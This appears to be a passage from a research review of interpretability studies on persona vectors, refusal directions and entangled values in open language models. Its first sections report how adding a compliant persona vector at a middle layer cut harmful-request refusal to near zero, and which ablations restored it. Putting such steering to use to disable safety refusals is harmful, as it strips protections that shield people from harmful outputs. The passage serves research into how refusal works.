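Persona directions can also interfere with refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a vector for a compliant persona, one that gives full and direct answers, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They added it at layer 20 while the models answered 313 harmful requests, then tried to restore refusal, either by adding the refusal direction or by ablating the compliant direction at one layer.

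| Edit | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Also refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Also refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Also refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Also compliant direction ablated at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Also compliant direction ablated at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
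| Also compliant direction ablated at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Also compliant direction ablated at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Also random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Steering cut Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of its responses counted as harmful. Another 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful. Zhong and Li call these responses degenerate because they are usually incoherent or off topic. The steered model remained coherent on 50 harmless questions.

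Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal, but the persona blocks it in the late layers, where it would turn into words. They explain that adding refusal early fails because the block comes later. But there may be another reason. In Llama, one safety classifier marked 98.1% of the resulting answers as unsafe, while a judge that looked for usable harmful information gave them an average of 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 3. This gap suggests odd or broken text more than successful compliance, and it resembles the split between classifiers that Dang and Ngo found. Zhong and Li also suspect that early addition causes a separate failure, and they base their argument on ablation instead.

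The ablation results depend heavily on where the researchers added the compliant vector, which was layer 20. Ablating the same direction at that layer, immediately after the addition, cancelled it exactly. Ablating at layer 18 came before the addition and couldn't undo it. By layers 22 and 24, the model had already computed with the vector, so ablation could reverse less of its effect. The same pattern would appear around whichever layer received the vector, so it doesn't show that the model normally controls refusal at layers 20 to 22. Repeating the sweep with the vector added at layer 10, or with the persona set by a prompt, would test that.

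Because the cancellation is exact, the layer-20 result is also a test of ablating the compliant direction at one layer of the ordinary model. That model refused almost as often as the unedited one. Adding the compliant persona is therefore enough to suppress refusal, but removing the component the model normally has along that direction leaves refusal almost unchanged.

Two directions can interact in this way even when they are at or near right angles at one layer, because a later layer can change one based on the other. Suppose a harmful request puts 5 units on the refusal direction, the model refuses above 3, and a later layer subtracts ReLU(p − 1) from refusal, where p is the component along the compliance direction. Normally p is 0 and the model refuses. Adding 6 units of compliance lowers refusal to 0, so the model no longer refuses, but ablating compliance changes nothing because p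 is already 0.

### Did the prompts put refusal into the persona?

Some of this interaction may come from how Zhong and Li built their vector. Half of their prompts suppressed compliance, and several of those told the model to refuse, deflect or lecture the user. A difference of means computed from such data will point partly away from refusal, even in a model where persona and refusal are unrelated.

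The compliant vector had a negative cosine with the refusal direction, −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li argue that these values are too small for the vector to work just by canceling refusal. But the effect depends on the vector's length as well as its angle. A vector 15 units long with a cosine of −0.18 removes 2.7 units along the refusal direction, and whether that is enough depends on how strong the refusal signal is. Projecting the refusal direction out of the compliant vector before adding it would test this. A second test would build the vector from contrast prompts that always lead to an answer and differ only in how forthcoming the character sounds. If refusal still fell in both tests, the link between compliance and refusal would lie in the model rather than in how the vector was built.

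The ten trait vectors are a weaker test, but their data is less suspect because their definitions don't mention refusing. Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B with each vector and counted how many harmful prompts got an unsafe answer. The rate was 25.3% without steering, rose to 29.8% with the inventive vector and 29.1% with the careless one, and fell to 21.1% with nervous and 20.5% with consistent. So persona vectors can affect refusal even when their definitions don't mention it, but these changes are small and the comparison doesn't include a random vector as a baseline.

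*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measures how much models' compliance with borderline requests varies across four persona prompts. Ablating the refusal direction raised average compliance in OLMo, an open model, from 75% to 100%, and shrank the differences between personas towards zero. This fits the idea that personas change compliance by acting on refusal, but once a model complies with everything, the differences have to disappear, whatever caused them. Requests that the ablated model still sometimes refuses would make a better test.

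### Traits that share a direction

Some of the trait vectors that Feng and colleagues describe as approximately orthogonal clearly overlap. The vectors for nervous and careless have a positive cosine, although the traits belong to different dimensions of personality, so removing nervousness would also remove some carelessness. If the cosine were 0.6, for example, ablating one vector would remove 36% of the other's squared length.

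To measure spill-over, Feng and colleagues kept the outgoing vector at a fixed strength and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. At layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. The pattern was similar at four neighbouring layers. This pair is therefore nearly independent, but the result doesn't carry over to pairs whose vectors overlap more. They say that the side effects of overlapping vectors remain predictable. That would help with steering, since a researcher could, for example, subtract a little carelessness to compensate, but it wouldn't make the traits separable by ablation.

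Similar vectors don't always have similar effects either. Adding the careless vector made Qwen answer more of the harmful prompts, while adding the nervous one made it answer fewer. Their effect on refusal seems to depend on how they differ. Combined traits can also conflict, but *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that two traits interfered only when steering could readily change both. Traits that the model already showed by default acted as anchors.

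Feng and colleagues think that nervous and careless overlap because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive or clumsy. If so, the model learned the association from those texts. But the overlap could also come from the contrast data. The model writes the answers that go into the average, and if it plays a nervous character by rambling and leaving things out, those answers will be both nervous and careless. The judge would not filter them out, because it checks only for the trait in question.

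Feng and colleagues repeated the extraction with prompts written by three smaller language models, and the vectors still steered well, with average scores between 8.93 and 9.28 out of 10, compared with 9.60 for the original prompts. This shows that the method works with different prompts, but not that the overlap between the nervous and careless vectors persists. A more direct check would be to have a second judge score every answer for carelessness, then compute the nervous vector only from nervous and calm answers that are equally careful. If its cosine with the careless vector stayed high, the model would represent the two traits in overlapping directions, whereas a cosine near zero would mean that the overlap came from the answers.

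### Moral value and grammar

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) has the best controls for telling the two explanations apart, though it studies judgments and not personas. It tests whether language models confuse moral goodness with good grammar and with high price. The researchers took 17 actions, from very good to very bad, and wrote each one with four levels of grammatical error. In people's ratings of the sentences, morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05, compared with 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B's ratings. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. Grammar, however, had little effect on the moral ratings.

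They then computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind of value and intervened on the moral one. Ordinary ablation did not have reliable effects, so they used what they call double ablation:

h′ = h − 2(h·d) d

Reversing the component instead of removing it turns a value of 3 into −3. In the middle layers of Qwen, this lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. Its grammar ratings moved closer to human ones, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, showed no consistent change.

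Cho and colleagues describe this as repairing the confusion by ablation, but reversing a direction can improve a rating even when removing it would not be enough. Suppose the grammar rating is g + 0.2m + 0.2m, where g is the grammar, m is the morality, and only the first 0.2m depends on d. Ablation leaves g + 0.2m. Reversal gives g − 0.2m + 0.2m = g, which looks like a complete repair only because the reversed term cancels the other one. The moral ratings suggest that some moral information does bypass d. If they depended only on d, reversing it should have made their correlation with human ratings strongly negative, but the correlation stayed at 0.68.

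The evidence that the overlap is in the model is much stronger here than for the trait vectors. The grammar direction came from pairs such as "I go" and "I goes", and the price direction from objects such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic one, so neither set of contrasts was about morality. The separate test sentences were designed so that morality and grammar varied independently, but in one layer of Qwen, their positions along the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75. The model's ratings, which were obtained without using any direction, showed the same overlap.

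Cho and colleagues also considered whether the model's moral and grammar ratings might be correlated only because bad deeds and bad grammar are both unusual. The correlation was still 0.40 after they matched the sentences for predictability under the model. The directions were also entangled in the base versions of the models, so chat training can't be the only cause.
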